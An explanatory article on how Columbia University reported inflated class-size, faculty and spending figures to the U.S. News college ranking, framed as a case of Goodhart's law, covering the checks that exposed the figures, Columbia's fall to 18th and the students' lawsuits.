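# Columbia University's misreported U.S. News data as a case of Goodhart's law

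## How the ranking turned reported figures into a position

In February 2022 Michael Thaddeus, a mathematician at Columbia University, showed in *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* that several figures used to rank Columbia 2nd in the U.S. News college ranking conflicted with the university's own public records. Columbia later admitted errors in two of those figures. It ranked 18th in the next edition.

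The episode looks like a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once rewards depend on it. How well it fits depends on how the ranking worked, especially where its numbers came from.

### The list and its pull on applicants

The U.S. News ranking is the yearly list of National Universities in "Best Colleges", a guide that the American publisher U.S. News & World Report has issued in some form since 1983. The magazine of that name last appeared in print in 2010; the ranking outlived it. An edition takes its name from the year after its release, so the 2022 edition, in which Columbia stood 2nd, came out in September 2021. The 2023 edition followed in September 2022, although U.S. News itself labelled that one "2022-2023", as in WTOP's *Key changes in how the 2022-2023 Best Colleges rankings were calculated* (2022). (WTOP is a Washington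 broadcaster whose website republishes U.S. News's own articles.)

Columbia entered the list at 18th in 1988. By the 2022 edition it shared 2nd place with Harvard and MIT, behind Princeton.

Universities try to climb the list. Clemson University publicly set a goal of reaching the top 20, then cut class sizes and changed how it presented salaries to score better, according to *U.S. News & World Report Best Colleges Ranking*, an archived overview of the list. Arizona State University tied its president's pay to a rise in rank.

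Colleges have some reason to care about their rank, because applicants respond to it and not only to the quality behind it. Luca and Smith (2013), in *Salience in Quality Disclosure*, used natural experiments to separate the effect of rank from that of quality. U.S. News sometimes revises its formula, which can change a college's rank even if its teaching stays the same. A rise of one place brought a 1-percentage-point increase in applications. When U.S. News listed colleges alphabetically, the ranking had no effect on applications, even though readers still had the quality data and the methodology.

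Meyer, Hanson and Hickman (2017), in *Perceptions of Institutional Quality*, studied what happened around 50th place, after which the printed guide continued on a new page. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cutoff and looks for a jump, on 2,613 yearly observations of National Universities and liberal arts colleges between 2004 and 2013. Applications fell by 2% to 6% when a college slipped out of the top 50, while U.S. News's own underlying quality score showed no corresponding drop. That estimate can't be applied to a university near the top of the list, but a jump at a page break is hard to explain by anything except the visibility of the rank.

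### The formula of the 2022 edition

The 2022 edition covered more than 1,400 colleges on up to 17 measures, by U.S. News's count. Each measure, or indicator, had a fixed weight. U.S. News printed a full table of weights for the 2019 edition, which survives in WTOP's *What's new in the 2019 U.S. News Best Colleges rankings* (2018), and its later articles record each change. For 2020 it dropped the ratings by high school counselors but kept expert opinion at 20% of the total, according to WTOP's *What changed in how the 2020 U.S. News Best Colleges rankings were calculated?* (2019). For 2021 it cut the weight of test scores, high school class standing and alumni giving to make room for student debt, as WTOP's *Key changes in how 2021 Best Colleges rankings were calculated* (2020) sets out. For 2022 it left every weight alone, according to WTOP's *Key changes in how 2022 best colleges rankings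 were calculated* (2021). Put together, the four articles give this formula:

| Group | Indicators and weights, 2022 edition | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Six-year graduation rate 17.6%; graduation rate compared with U.S. News's prediction 8%; first-year retention 4.4%; graduation rate of Pell Grant students 2.5%; that rate compared with other students' 2.5%; average student debt 3%; share of graduates with debt 2% | 40% |
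| Faculty resources | Class size 8%; faculty salaries 7%; faculty with terminal degrees 3%; full-time faculty 1%; student-faculty ratio 1% | 20% |
| Expert opinion | Peer assessment survey 20% | 20% |
| Financial resources | Spending per student 10% | 10% |
| Student excellence | SAT and ACT scores 5%; high school class standing 2% | 7% |
| Alumni giving | Share of alumni who donate 3% | 3% |

A terminal degree is the highest degree usual in a field, often a doctorate. Pell Grants are federal grants to students from low-income families. Thaddeus, who worked from the 2022 methodology pages, gives the same weights for the indicators he examined. The four faculty and class-size figures he checked against other records accounted for 13% of the total weight, financial resources for another 10%, and the three figures based directly on graduation rates for 22.6%.

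"Financial resources" meant annual spending per student on instruction, research, public service and several kinds of administration, not the size of a university's endowment. U.S. News scaled down the research and public service part according to the share of students who were undergraduates, so a dollar reported as instruction could add more to a university's score than the same dollar reported as research.

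Only the peer assessment survey came from outside the university in question. In it, presidents, provosts and admissions deans rated other institutions. Thaddeus passes on Malcolm Gladwell's objection that these officials may take much of their information from the previous year's ranking, in which case a fifth of the score partly echoes the last one. Many officials do not answer at all. The response rate fell from 68% in 1989 to 48% in 2009, and later to 30.8%, as Kelchen reports in *Making Sense of Changes to the U.S. News Rankings Methodology*. (Kelchen edits the data for a competing ranking, at *Washington Monthly*.)

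The other 80% consisted of statistics that originated with the universities. They reached U.S. News by more than one route, and the route matters for anyone who wants to check them:

- IPEDS, the US Department of Education's public database, holds figures that every university taking part in federal student aid must file by law. They include graduation rates, spending and counts of full-time and part-time faculty.
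- The Common Data Set is a standard form that U.S. News, the College Board and the publisher Peterson's coordinate. Filling it in and publishing it is voluntary. All but eight of the top 100 universities posted one, and Columbia was among the eight.
- U.S. News also sent universities its own survey, whose definitions largely followed the Common Data Set. If a university left the survey blank, U.S. News drew heavily on federal data instead.

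The government does not require universities to report class size, the most heavily weighted of the faculty indicators, so the only official document readers could check it against was a university's Common Data Set, if the university published it. Universities also supply the IPEDS data themselves, so comparing it with the U.S. News figures can reveal inconsistencies but not errors repeated in both. Thaddeus describes U.S. News's own vetting as "cursory", lax enough to let many inaccuracies through.

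### From a percentage to a place

U.S. News first had to turn the raw counts for each indicator into a single number. For class size, it sorted a university's undergraduate classes into five bands: under 20 students, 20 to 29, 30 to 39, 40 to 49, and 50 or more. It then took a weighted average of the percentages of classes in each band, giving more weight to smaller classes, and kept the weights secret. For each school, it published only the percentages of classes with under 20 students and with 50 or more. From the 2022 edition on, it averaged two years of class-size data to reduce swings between editions.

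One cannot add a class-size percentage to a salary in dollars, so each indicator then needed a common scale. Spivey Consulting's *Understanding the U.S. News & World Report Rankings*, a guide from an admissions consultancy, notes that U.S. News standardised and scaled each piece of data. In the usual statistical sense, to standardise a figure is to subtract the average across all schools and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how far schools typically lie from that average. If $z_j$ is a school's standardised result on indicator $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight, the total is

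$$S = \sum_j w_j z_j.$$

U.S. News converted the total to a score between 0 and 100, displayed it as a whole number and ordered the schools by it. Meyer and colleagues point out that readers see the rank, which U.S. News printed in bold or in colour, much more than the score.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the weighted totals run from −2 for the weakest school to +2 for the strongest, and U.S. News rescales that range to 0 to 100, so that one unit of the total equals 25 points. If a university improves its class-size result by one standard deviation and changes nothing else, its total rises by 0.08 × 1 = 0.08 and its score by 0.08 × 25 = 2 points. The same improvement would add 0.75 points for terminal degrees and 0.25 points for the student-faculty ratio. All three gains would be smaller if the totals were spread over a wider range.

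Two points out of 100 can matter a lot because scores bunch together. In *Breaking into the Top 10*, an administrator at Grinnell College found that the top ten in the parallel list of liberal arts colleges ran from 100 down to about 87, while the next ten all lay within two points of each other. In a stretch like that, the invented gain would move a college up about ten places.

The bunching also means that small moves carry little information. Kuncl and his co-authors, who had all worked at the University of Rochester, rebuilt the ranking model. They concluded that for most universities in the top 40, a move of two places or fewer is noise, according to *Rankings Noise* (2014) from AACRAO, the American association of registrars and admissions officers. By that standard, Columbia's rise from 3rd in the 2021 edition to 2nd in the 2022 edition, which its officials celebrated, meant little.

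Improving honestly was expensive on at least some indicators. By the same model, Rochester, then in the mid-30s, would have had to spend about $12,000 more per student to gain one place, according to Higher Ed Dive. Adjusting class sizes may have been a cheaper way to rise. *Modeling and Simulating U.S. News & World Report College Rankings* (AlQatami, 2021) found that the share of classes with fewer than 20 students was among the five figures with the most potential to raise the rank of Macalester College in Minnesota. A college can raise that share by capping a course at 19 students instead of 20, which puts the class in the best size band but makes almost no difference to its students.

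### Target, proxy and Goodhart's law

Applicants want a good undergraduate education, and this is the target that U.S. News tries to measure. Because no one can measure it directly, U.S. News used proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for the target. One proxy was the share of classes with fewer than 20 students. Small classes tend to go with attentive teaching, so this share is a reasonable proxy as long as that remains true.

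A university can have mostly small classes even though most of its enrolments are in large ones. Thaddeus imagines a university with 90 classes of 5 students and 10 classes of 500. Ninety per cent of its classes are small, which would be an excellent figure in the ranking, but the large classes hold 5,000 of its 5,450 enrolments, or about 92%. He suggests a better measure, the median class size across all enrolments, which for this university is 500.

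Suppose the university now merges its ten lectures into five lectures of 1,000 students each. It then has 95 classes. Almost 95% of them are small, up from 90%, and about 5% have 50 students or more, down from 10%. Both of the percentages that U.S. News published have improved without any false reporting, although every student in a lecture is worse off.

This kind of separation is usually called Goodhart's law, though the economist Charles Goodhart meant something narrower. *Problems of monetary management* (Goodhart, 1975) was about British monetary policy after a change of system in 1971. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". A regularity here is a relation that has held in past data, such as one between interest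 rates and the demand for money. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) stresses that the relation may be genuine. But it depends on the institutions in place when the data were collected, and a policy that relies on the relation can change the conditions that made it hold. Goodhart has called the law "a throwaway line in a speech" in an interview that appears in Radix UK's *Big data*.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated a similar law in the 1970s from studying social programmes. The more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, he argued, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it should monitor. A police force, for example, can corrupt its crime figures by misrecording crimes, or distort its work by neglecting crimes that the figures do not count.

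The best-known version is later than either. In *‘Improving ratings’*, an anthropologist's account of audit in British universities, Strathern (1997) wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." By "target" she meant the number people aim at, which is the proxy in the terms used above, not what they originally wanted. Her subject was close to the U.S. News ranking. One of her examples is the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more everyone expects them to get one.

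Thaddeus names both Campbell's law and Goodhart's law in a footnote to his discussion of terminal degrees. He worries there that a university under pressure to raise its share of faculty with doctorates will hire for the degree and pass over better teachers and artists who lack one. That harm could occur even if every university reported its faculty accurately. He treats false figures as an additional problem beyond the one the two laws describe.

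## The figures Columbia reported and how they were checked

In *Michael Thaddeus*, Epstein's (2022) interview for a Columbia student magazine, Thaddeus said that he was on sabbatical when Columbia reached 2nd place and wondered how it could be competing so well with richer universities. He paid for a subscription to U.S. News's detailed data and read that 82.5% of Columbia's undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. His doubts began with this figure, because calculus classes in his own department had far more than 20 students, and most seminars in the Core Curriculum, Columbia's set of required general courses, had caps a little above 20 and nearly filled up.

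He then checked every other figure for which he could find a second source. In the interview, he called the class-size figure "flat-out wrong", considered the spending figure a matter of very poor judgement, and said that Columbia seemed to have followed the rules for graduation rates, but that the rules were bad.

### Class size

Columbia reported that 82.5% of its classes had fewer than 20 students, the highest figure in the top 100. Chicago was second at 78.9%, and the median for all 392 National Universities was 47.9%. Columbia also reported that 8.9% of its classes had 50 students or more, which left only 8.6% with 20 to 49 students, a range that included most Core sections and many lecture courses.

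Thaddeus counted class sizes independently using Columbia's Directory of Classes, a public website that gives the enrolment of every course section. The 2022 U.S. News rankings drew on classes from fall 2019 and fall 2020. Columbia had already taken those listings down, but the Internet Archive had copies. With fall 2021 added, he had 17,283 records, according to the notes published with the data in *Spreadsheet on Undergraduate Class Sizes at Columbia* (Thaddeus, 2022). He then applied the exclusions in the Common Data Set, which U.S. News told him its survey also used. These remove laboratory and discussion sections attached to a lecture, independent research, non-credit courses and classes with a single student. This left 4,737 classes for fall 2019 and fall 2020.

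He could not apply one of the rules. A class counts only if at least one undergraduate is enrolled, and the directory does not show who the students are. For 3,798 of the classes this hardly mattered, because Columbia describes courses with those numbers as aimed at least partly at undergraduates. The other 939 were graduate-level classes in the arts, sciences and engineering, which undergraduates sometimes take. He therefore worked out two extreme cases:

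- If undergraduates took none of the 939, then 62.7% of the classes that count had under 20 students and 12.4% had 50 or more.
- If undergraduates took all of them, the figures were 66.9% and 10.6%.

The true value probably lies in between, though it could be higher if undergraduates took only the small graduate classes. Thaddeus considered this absurdly improbable, but he calculated that even then the share of small classes would be only 69.1%.

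He also tested the method on Barnard College, a separate institution whose courses appear in the same directory and which does publish a Common Data Set. He found that 73.6% of Barnard classes had under 20 students, "in exact agreement" with what Barnard had told U.S. News. The match was partly luck, because his figure pools two autumns, while Barnard's published counts give 73.6% for fall 2020 alone and 76.6% for both autumns together. His result for the two autumns was therefore three points too low, probably because the method missed about a sixth of Barnard's classes. An error of that size is too small to account for the gap in Columbia's figure, which was at least 15 points too high.

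Columbia first responded in March 2022 that the directory is not an official enrolment record certified by its registrar. *Columbia Claims It Deserves Its No. 2 Rank* (Byrne, 2022) quotes the university's statement that his conclusions "should be expected to diverge from our official count".

The official count was worse for Columbia than Thaddeus's estimate. In its first public Common Data Set, Columbia University (2022) listed 1,965 undergraduate classes for fall 2021, of which 1,123, or 57%, had under 20 students and 284, or 14.5%, had 50 or more. The count covers a single, later semester, and Columbia could see which classes had undergraduates in them, so it is not a recalculation of the 82.5%. Some of the difference may also reflect real growth in class sizes. Thaddeus estimated that the median class size across all enrolments rose from 38 in fall 2019 to 43 in fall 2021. But growth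 of that size can't plausibly explain a fall in the share of small classes from 82.5% to 57% in a year or two.

Nobody outside Columbia knows exactly how it arrived at 82.5%, but a similar figure from another Columbia programme is easier to trace. Columbia's online engineering master's degree had ranked 1st in a separate U.S. News list for five years. Columbia reported that 88.7% of the programme's classes had under 10 students, while no rival in the top ten reached 60%. In April 2022, Thaddeus (2022) showed how the figure could be so high. The directory listed online students as a separate section, although they got recordings of the same lectures as the students on campus, did the same assignments and took the same exams. One robotics class had 101 students in the room and 5 online, so counting the online students separately produced a class of 5. Columbia could have divided the online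 students into even smaller sections and improved the figure again without changing the teaching.

### Terminal degrees and full-time faculty

Columbia reported that 100% of its full-time faculty had a terminal degree, compared with 94% at Princeton and 91% at Harvard. The online bulletin of Columbia College, the main undergraduate school, lists 958 full-time faculty. Thaddeus found 66 among them whose highest degree, if any, was a bachelor's or a master's, a count he corrected from 69. He didn't count anyone with a master of fine arts, which the Common Data Set accepts as terminal. Most of the 66 taught languages or belonged to the School of the Arts, and one was the Nobel Prize-winning novelist Orhan Pamuk.

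He had no such list for the professional schools, so he assumed in Columbia's favour that everyone there had a terminal degree. Columbia had 1,602 full-time faculty outside medicine, so the true share could be at most (1,602 − 66) / 1,602, or about 96%. Including the medical faculty, whom the Common Data Set leaves out, would raise the total to 4,381 and the maximum share to only 98.5%.

Columbia officials replied that Thaddeus was fixated on the PhD, which is not the relevant degree in fields such as writing. According to the New York Times article *U.S. News ranked Columbia No. 2* (2022), they believed they had some leeway in deciding which degrees counted as terminal and said they had rounded the figure up to 100%. Columbia University's fall 2021 data show that 1,523 of 1,598 full-time faculty (95.3%) had terminal degrees, which is too far from 100% for rounding to explain.

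The share of faculty who work full-time carried little weight in the formula, but here the conflict between records is the starkest. U.S. News counts each part-time teacher as one third of a full-time one. Columbia told U.S. News that, outside medicine, it had 1,601 full-time and 173 part-time faculty:

$$\frac{1{,}601}{1{,}601 + 173/3} \approx 96.5\%$$

For the same autumn it told the US Department of Education that it had 1,583 full-time and 1,662 part-time faculty:

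$$\frac{1{,}583}{1{,}583 + 1{,}662/3} \approx 74.1\%$$

The first result put Columbia ahead of Harvard, Princeton, Yale and MIT, while the second was the lowest of any university in the top 100. Columbia supplied all four counts, so the comparison doesn't rely on any estimate by Thaddeus. U.S. News excludes a few groups that the government includes, such as administrators with faculty status, but he thought these groups were much too small to account for nearly 1,500 people.

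Columbia may have left out part-time faculty who teach only graduate students. The U.S. News definition does not allow that, and it would not fully explain the 96.5% full-time figure Columbia reported. In fall 2021, Columbia had 1,589 part-time faculty, of whom 353 taught a class with at least one undergraduate. Counting all of them gives 75% full-time, and counting only the 353 gives 93%. The narrower count does have some merit as a guide for applicants, and Thaddeus himself told Epstein that most of the people who teach Columbia undergraduates are full-time.

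### The student-faculty ratio

Columbia had reported 6 students per faculty member every year since 2008. The problem with this ratio was whom Columbia counted. The rule excludes students and faculty in stand-alone graduate or professional programmes, such as law or medicine, where faculty teach almost only graduate students. Graduate students in engineering and in the arts and sciences still count, because their faculty also teach undergraduates.

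Thaddeus therefore added 2,401 graduate students in engineering and 3,182 in arts and sciences to 8,144 undergraduates, for a total of 13,727, again counting each part-time student as a third. The two faculties had 1,207 full-time members. If part-time faculty were as few as Columbia told U.S. News, they can be ignored, and the ratio is 13,727 / 1,207, or about 11 to 1. If they were as numerous as Columbia told the government, and spread evenly, the ratio falls to 11.4 × 0.741, a little over 8 to 1. So the range from 8 to 11 comes mostly from Columbia's two incompatible counts of its part-time faculty.

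Columbia's filing from 2008, when the government still asked for details, shows that it had counted only undergraduates in its student-faculty ratio. Thaddeus found that all of the top ten universities in the U.S. News ranking appeared to do the same. The University of Pennsylvania used to say so in a note to its government filing, and at Johns Hopkins the ratio fell from 10:1 to 7:1 in a single year. He calls this bending the government's rules, not breaking them, because its instructions make the worksheet optional and refer to a ratio "for undergraduate programs". The Common Data Set's instructions did not allow this, and less prestigious universities that followed them looked worse as a result.

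*U.S. News ranked Columbia No. 2* reports that Columbia officials responded that the ratio would be lower than 6 to 1 if they included all part-time faculty, and that they believed they were complying with the spirit of what U.S. News wanted. They did not change the method that year. Columbia University still gives a ratio of 6 to 1 for fall 2021, based on 8,393 students and 1,370 faculty, and notes in a footnote that the student count includes only undergraduates. But the faculty count includes everyone in the schools that teach both undergraduates and graduate students, so a professor who spends half her time on doctoral students is counted in full even though those students are excluded.

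Columbia now reports a student-faculty ratio of 11 to 1, at the upper end of what Thaddeus had calculated for 2020. The 2025–26 instructions explicitly ask for "undergraduate and graduate students", as in UC San Diego's *Common Data Set 2025-2026*. Columbia University's *Understanding Columbia's Common Data Set* attributes the new figure to a change in the instructions and adds that Columbia and many peers had previously used an undergraduate-only ratio. The Common Data Set's *CDS 2025–26* (2025) summary says only that the wording was refined and the old exclusions still apply.

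### Patient care as instruction

Columbia told the government it had spent $3.1 billion on instruction in 2019–20, the largest sum in dispute. The figure was the highest among more than 6,000 institutions, more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton reported combined, and over $100,000 per student. Salaries of full-time faculty outside medicine came to $289 million, about 9% of the reported spending.

Thaddeus compared this filing with Columbia's published financial statements for the same year. The totals agree to the dollar, but the categories do not (all amounts in millions of dollars):

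| Category | Report to the government | Financial statements |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 3,126 | 2,062, including educational administration |
| Research | 763 | 660 |
| Patient care | not listed | 1,215 |
| Buildings, depreciation and interest | spread over other categories | 651 |
| Everything else | 1,148 | 448 |
| **Total** | **5,037** | **5,037** |

The spending Columbia reported to the government must include the $1.2 billion of patient care somewhere, and Thaddeus concluded that much of it was counted as instruction. The government's format legitimately accounts for part of the difference between the two instruction figures, because it requires universities to spread building costs, depreciation and interest over their other activities. But even if Columbia had assigned all $651 million of these costs to instruction, its instruction figure would be about $2.7 billion, still some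 $400 million less than it reported.

The choice of category helped Columbia in the ranking. Only about a third of its students were undergraduates, so under U.S. News's scaling a dollar reported as research counted about a third as much as a dollar reported as instruction. Columbia ranked 9th for financial resources, ahead of Princeton in 13th, although Princeton had more than eight times the endowment per student.

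Columbia largely confirmed the facts on this point and defended the practice. Officials said in *U.S. News ranked Columbia No. 2* that Columbia's medical programmes teach the equivalent of almost 4,000 full-time students, and that teaching and care often happen at the same time. That is surely true of some care, but Thaddeus doubts that it is true of most, because Columbia's clinical faculty handled about 2.3 million outpatient and emergency visits in 2018–19 while helping to teach 647 medical students, or more than 3,500 visits per student. Columbia's wider count of 4,000 students still gives about 575 visits per student.

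Not every university with a medical centre counted patient care as instruction. New York University listed $6.77 billion of patient care in its 2020 financial statements but reported only $1.79 billion of instruction to the government, slightly less than the $1.96 billion of instruction in those statements. It ranked 29th for financial resources. Yale and Wake Forest, however, seem to have put patient care under "academic support", which helps in the ranking just as much as counting it as instruction.

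Thaddeus concedes in a footnote that the right category is "a subtle question". The government form has a category for hospital services, where Pennsylvania reported $6.8 billion, but the instructions reserve it for hospitals that belong to the university. Columbia's doctors work in hospitals that are only affiliated with it. He thought the best fit was a miscellaneous category that few universities chose and that did not count toward the ranking. He makes a strong case that applicants can learn very little about teaching from the $3.1 billion figure. It is much less clear whether Columbia broke an accounting rule by reporting it, and he does not claim to have shown that.

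### Graduation rates without transfer students

Thaddeus found nothing wrong in the reporting of graduation rates. U.S. News listed a six-year graduation rate of 96% for Columbia, which he could reproduce from government data. The figure leaves out students who transfer in from other colleges, as it does for every university. Few of Columbia's rivals had many transfer students, but at Columbia they made up over 30% of incoming undergraduates in fall 2020. Most enrol in its School of General Studies, which serves people who have taken a break from education.

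Of the students who entered Columbia in 2012–13, the last group with full data, 96% of non-transfers and 85% of transfers graduated within six years, for a combined rate of 92%. Thaddeus calculated that counting transfers at every university would move Columbia from 6th place to 26th on this measure. A drop of four percentage points would move it so far because the leading universities' rates are so close together. Counting transfers lowers the rate more among students with Pell Grants, from 93% to 83%.

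Six years is a harsher limit for General Studies students, which is a reason to treat transfer students separately. About a quarter of General Studies students attend part-time, according to Columbia University, and they may pause their studies for work. But transfer students also arrive with credits, and at the University of California they graduate at higher rates than other students. Extra time doesn't close the gap at Columbia, where the eight-year rates were 96% for other students and 88% for transfer students. Thaddeus suspects money is part of the reason, since Columbia's transfer students are more likely to have Pell Grants and tend to receive less generous aid from the university. The gap did not affect Columbia's rank.

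### What Columbia conceded

In June 2022 Columbia announced that it would not submit data to U.S. News that year while it reviewed its figures. Columbia University's *Provost Mary Boyce's Statement Regarding U.S. News and World Report's Undergraduate Survey* said the university had long had what it "believed to be a thorough process". Columbia published the results of the review on 9 September in *Provost Mary Boyce Announces Release of Two Common Data Sets* (2022). It admitted to "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" for class size and terminal degrees, which made up 11% of the ranking formula, and said it deeply regretted the deficiencies.

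Columbia explained its count of faculty with terminal degrees fairly well. It had relied on its own requirements for appointing people to a given rank instead of looking up their degrees, and in some disciplines those requirements differ from the Common Data Set's definition of a terminal degree. A lecturer who met Columbia's requirements could therefore be counted as having a terminal degree without having one.

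Columbia's explanation for the class-size figures is less complete. It said its old methods had counted too many classes with under 20 students and too few with 20 to 29, but it did not say what the methods were. Misplacing classes between those two bands does not seem to explain the whole discrepancy. In the fall 2021 data, moving every class of 20 to 29 students into the smallest band would bring that band's share to 77%, still below the 82.5% originally reported. It also would not change the share of classes with 50 or more students, which was 8.9% in the old report and 14.5% in the new data. The semesters differ, so this is not conclusive, but there may have been another error.

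Columbia did not concede errors in the share of full-time faculty, the student-faculty ratio or the spending figure. Yet the Common Data Set it released that day listed 1,589 part-time faculty, while U.S. News had received a figure of 173 a year earlier. Thaddeus pointed to this contradiction when Jain interviewed him for *U.S. News whistleblower says ‘no one has taken responsibility’*. Jain found that more than a year after the controversy began, Columbia had still not publicly explained how the errors happened. The consultancy Ankura had reviewed the methods behind the new data, but Columbia did not mention any finding about who had produced the old figures or why.

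Whether anyone meant to deceive U.S. News remains unknown. Columbia maintained in March 2022 that it worked "in good faith", and a later legal settlement did not require it to admit wrongdoing, according to TaxProf Blog's *Columbia Settles Class Action Lawsuit Over Its Submission of Incorrect Data* (2025). Thaddeus found that every discrepancy between the student and faculty figures and other records favoured Columbia. This is hard to explain by random mistakes, since some of those should have hurt it. But the same pattern could arise without deliberate falsification if an office rechecked figures that looked too low and accepted those that looked good.

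## The fall to 18th, the lawsuits and the changed formula

### Columbia loses its rank

In March 2022, Robert Morse, the chief data strategist at U.S. News, asked Columbia to substantiate its figures. He asked about the numbers of full-time and part-time faculty, the number of full-time faculty with terminal degrees, the student-faculty ratio, class sizes and educational spending, according to a U.S. News post quoted in I Love the Upper West Side, a neighbourhood news site. His request covered everything Thaddeus had questioned except the graduation rate.

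Columbia stood by its data at first. On 30 June, one day before the deadline for the 2023 edition, it announced that it could not finish its review in time and would not submit any data. A week later U.S. News removed Columbia's rank from the 2022 edition, which had been out for ten months. According to AP's *Incomplete grade?*, U.S. News said it did so because Columbia had failed to substantiate its data, not because any figure had turned out to be false.

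Columbia also lost its rank in the lists for best value and social mobility, as Higher Ed Dive reported. It stayed in others, such as those for undergraduate teaching and innovation, which do not rely on data from the universities themselves. U.S. News had used this sanction before. It left the University of California, Berkeley unranked in the 2019 edition over misreported alumni donations, according to BestColleges' *Columbia Loses No. 2 Spot in College Ranking. Now What?*

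Columbia admitted the errors in its data on class size and terminal degrees on Friday 9 September. On Monday 12 September, U.S. News released its 2023 rankings, in which Columbia tied with Notre Dame for 18th. Drozdowski (2022) pointed out in *Columbia Drops to No. 18 in Latest College Ranking* that this made Columbia the lowest-placed university in the Ivy League, just behind Cornell.

### How U.S. News arrived at 18th

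U.S. News discarded all the data Columbia had sent it the year before. In a statement quoted by I Love the Upper West Side, Morse said he was "not confident in the accuracy" of that data. He instead used data from the National Center for Education Statistics, which runs IPEDS, from the College Scorecard, a federal database on graduates' debts and earnings, and from U.S. News's own peer assessment survey. Columbia fell to 18th. It published new data that September but did not submit any to U.S. News, contrary to what the same article reports.

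For indicators with no outside source, U.S. News used what it called "assigned competitive set values", according to The Daily Beast's *Columbia Tumbles Down U.S. News' List After Admitting to Fudging Data*. U.S. News fills in these numbers when a university does not supply its own. The methodology page described them as "lower than most schools' actual values" but gave no rule for setting them. Colin Diver, a former president of Reed College, told BestColleges that U.S. News had often used a figure 15% below the average of a school's peers.

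For Columbia, this could mean a figure of about 41% for the share of small classes, compared with its corrected share of 57%. The estimate is 15% below 47.9%, the median among National Universities in the 2022 edition, used here as a stand-in for the peer average.

Neither Morse's statement nor the news coverage listed the indicators that received assigned values, so one has to infer them from what the federal government collects. It does not collect class sizes or the degrees that faculty hold. The 2023 edition kept the weights of the 2022 edition, so the disputed indicators probably worked out like this:

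| Indicator and weight | Likely basis of the 18th place | Compared with Columbia's real position |
|---|---|---|
| Class size, 8% | Assigned value | Probably too low: the corrected share of small classes was above the previous edition's median |
| Terminal degrees, 3% | Assigned value | Probably too low: the corrected 95.3% was above what Harvard and Princeton had reported |
| Full-time faculty, 1% | Federal data | Much closer than the old figure, though the federal count covers a wider group of faculty |
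| Student-faculty ratio, 1% | Federal data | Still flattering if Columbia went on counting only undergraduates |
| Spending per student, 10% | Federal data | Still flattering if Columbia went on reporting patient care as instruction |

If this is right, U.S. News used neither the old figures nor the corrected ones for the two indicators Columbia admitted misreporting. High school class standing and alumni giving, together worth another 5%, may also have received assigned values. The largest sum in dispute, the $3.1 billion for instruction, came from Columbia's filing with the government, so switching to federal data would not have removed that kind of inflation.

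### What the drop of 16 places measures

For an indicator with an assigned value, the loss in the weighted total has two parts. With $w$ for the indicator's weight and $z$ for a standardised result, as before:

$$w\,(z_{\text{reported}} - z_{\text{assigned}}) = \underbrace{w\,(z_{\text{reported}} - z_{\text{true}})}_{\text{inflation removed}} + \underbrace{w\,(z_{\text{true}} - z_{\text{assigned}})}_{\text{cost of not submitting}}$$

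Suppose a university reported a class-size result one standard deviation better than the truth, and U.S. News then assigned it a value one standard deviation worse than the truth. On the invented scale used earlier, where one unit of the total equals 25 points, the university would lose 4 points. Only 2 of those would correct the false figure, and the other 2 would come from the assigned value being worse than the true result. The published score shows only the combined effect. In Columbia's case, the true result and the assigned value are both unknown because U.S. News kept the weights of its five class-size bands secret.

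Not submitting data can greatly lower a college's rank. Reed College stopped sending data to U.S. News in 1995. A team of its students later reverse-engineered the formula, put in the college's real numbers, and concluded that Reed should have ranked 38th in 2019, while U.S. News had placed it 90th, according to BestColleges. This 52-place gap can't be carried over to Columbia because Reed is on a different list, for liberal arts colleges. Nobody seems to have published a similar recalculation for Columbia. It would have to combine Columbia's corrected figures with the rules of a single edition.

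Those rules also changed between the two editions, although the weights did not. WTOP lists several changes that involve the disputed figures, including a return to a single year of data for class sizes and faculty salaries, after U.S. News had used two-year averages in the 2022 edition. U.S. News also began to count part-time faculty in the share with terminal degrees, which could matter a good deal at Columbia, which had nearly 1,600 of them. The new rules also applied to universities that did submit their data, and their results could move Columbia up or down.

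The New York Times later wrote that the discrepancies "caused Columbia to drop to No. 18", according to an extract on TaxProf Blog. They did set off the events that led to the drop. But the 16-place fall reflects Columbia's not submitting data and the changed rules as well as the removal of false figures, and some disputed figures may have remained in the calculation, so it doesn't measure how much Columbia's reporting had inflated its rank. Given the assigned values, a recalculation could well have put Columbia somewhere between 2nd and 18th, though the disputed spending figure makes even that uncertain.

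Thaddeus criticized the new rank as well. According to The Daily Beast, he told the New York Times that U.S. News had in effect "pulled these numbers out of the air", and that a fall from 2nd to 18th in one year discredited the whole ranking. The size of the fall is weaker evidence than he suggests, since any ranking should change when its inputs are replaced. His complaint about the assigned values is stronger, because U.S. News presented 18th as Columbia's position among American universities when part of the score probably rested on values that did not describe any particular university.

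Assigned values put a university with good figures at a disadvantage if it withholds them, although U.S. News maintained that schools "incur no explicit penalty" for withholding data. A university also benefits from submitting inflated figures until somebody checks them.

### The students' lawsuits

Students first sued Columbia on 12 July 2022, within days of U.S. News removing it from the 2022 edition. By September, the university faced two proposed class actions. Drozdowski reported that the suits sought more than $5 million and accused Columbia of knowing that its rank rested on "lies and fabricated data". The students argued that the false figures had enticed them to enrol and allowed Columbia to overcharge them.

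Judge Paul Gardephe threw out most of the case in March 2024 but let some of the plaintiffs revise their complaint, according to *In re*, a case history from the legal news service Law360. The two sides filed a settlement with the court on 30 June 2025. Columbia agreed to pay $9 million and denied wrongdoing. Stempel reported for Reuters that the settlement applied to about 22,000 people who were undergraduates between the autumn of 2016 and the spring of 2022.

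The students' lawyers planned to ask for up to a third of the money. A full third would leave about $6 million, or $273 for each student if all of them claimed. That is about 0.4% of a year's tuition at Columbia, which was about $65,000 in 2022 according to *Columbia University ranking scandal raises questions over sky-high value* (Hetzner, 2022).

The settlement needed the judge's final approval, which The College Investor, a personal finance website, described as pending. The latest event in Law360's case history is the filing of the settlement, and there is no sign of a final ruling since.

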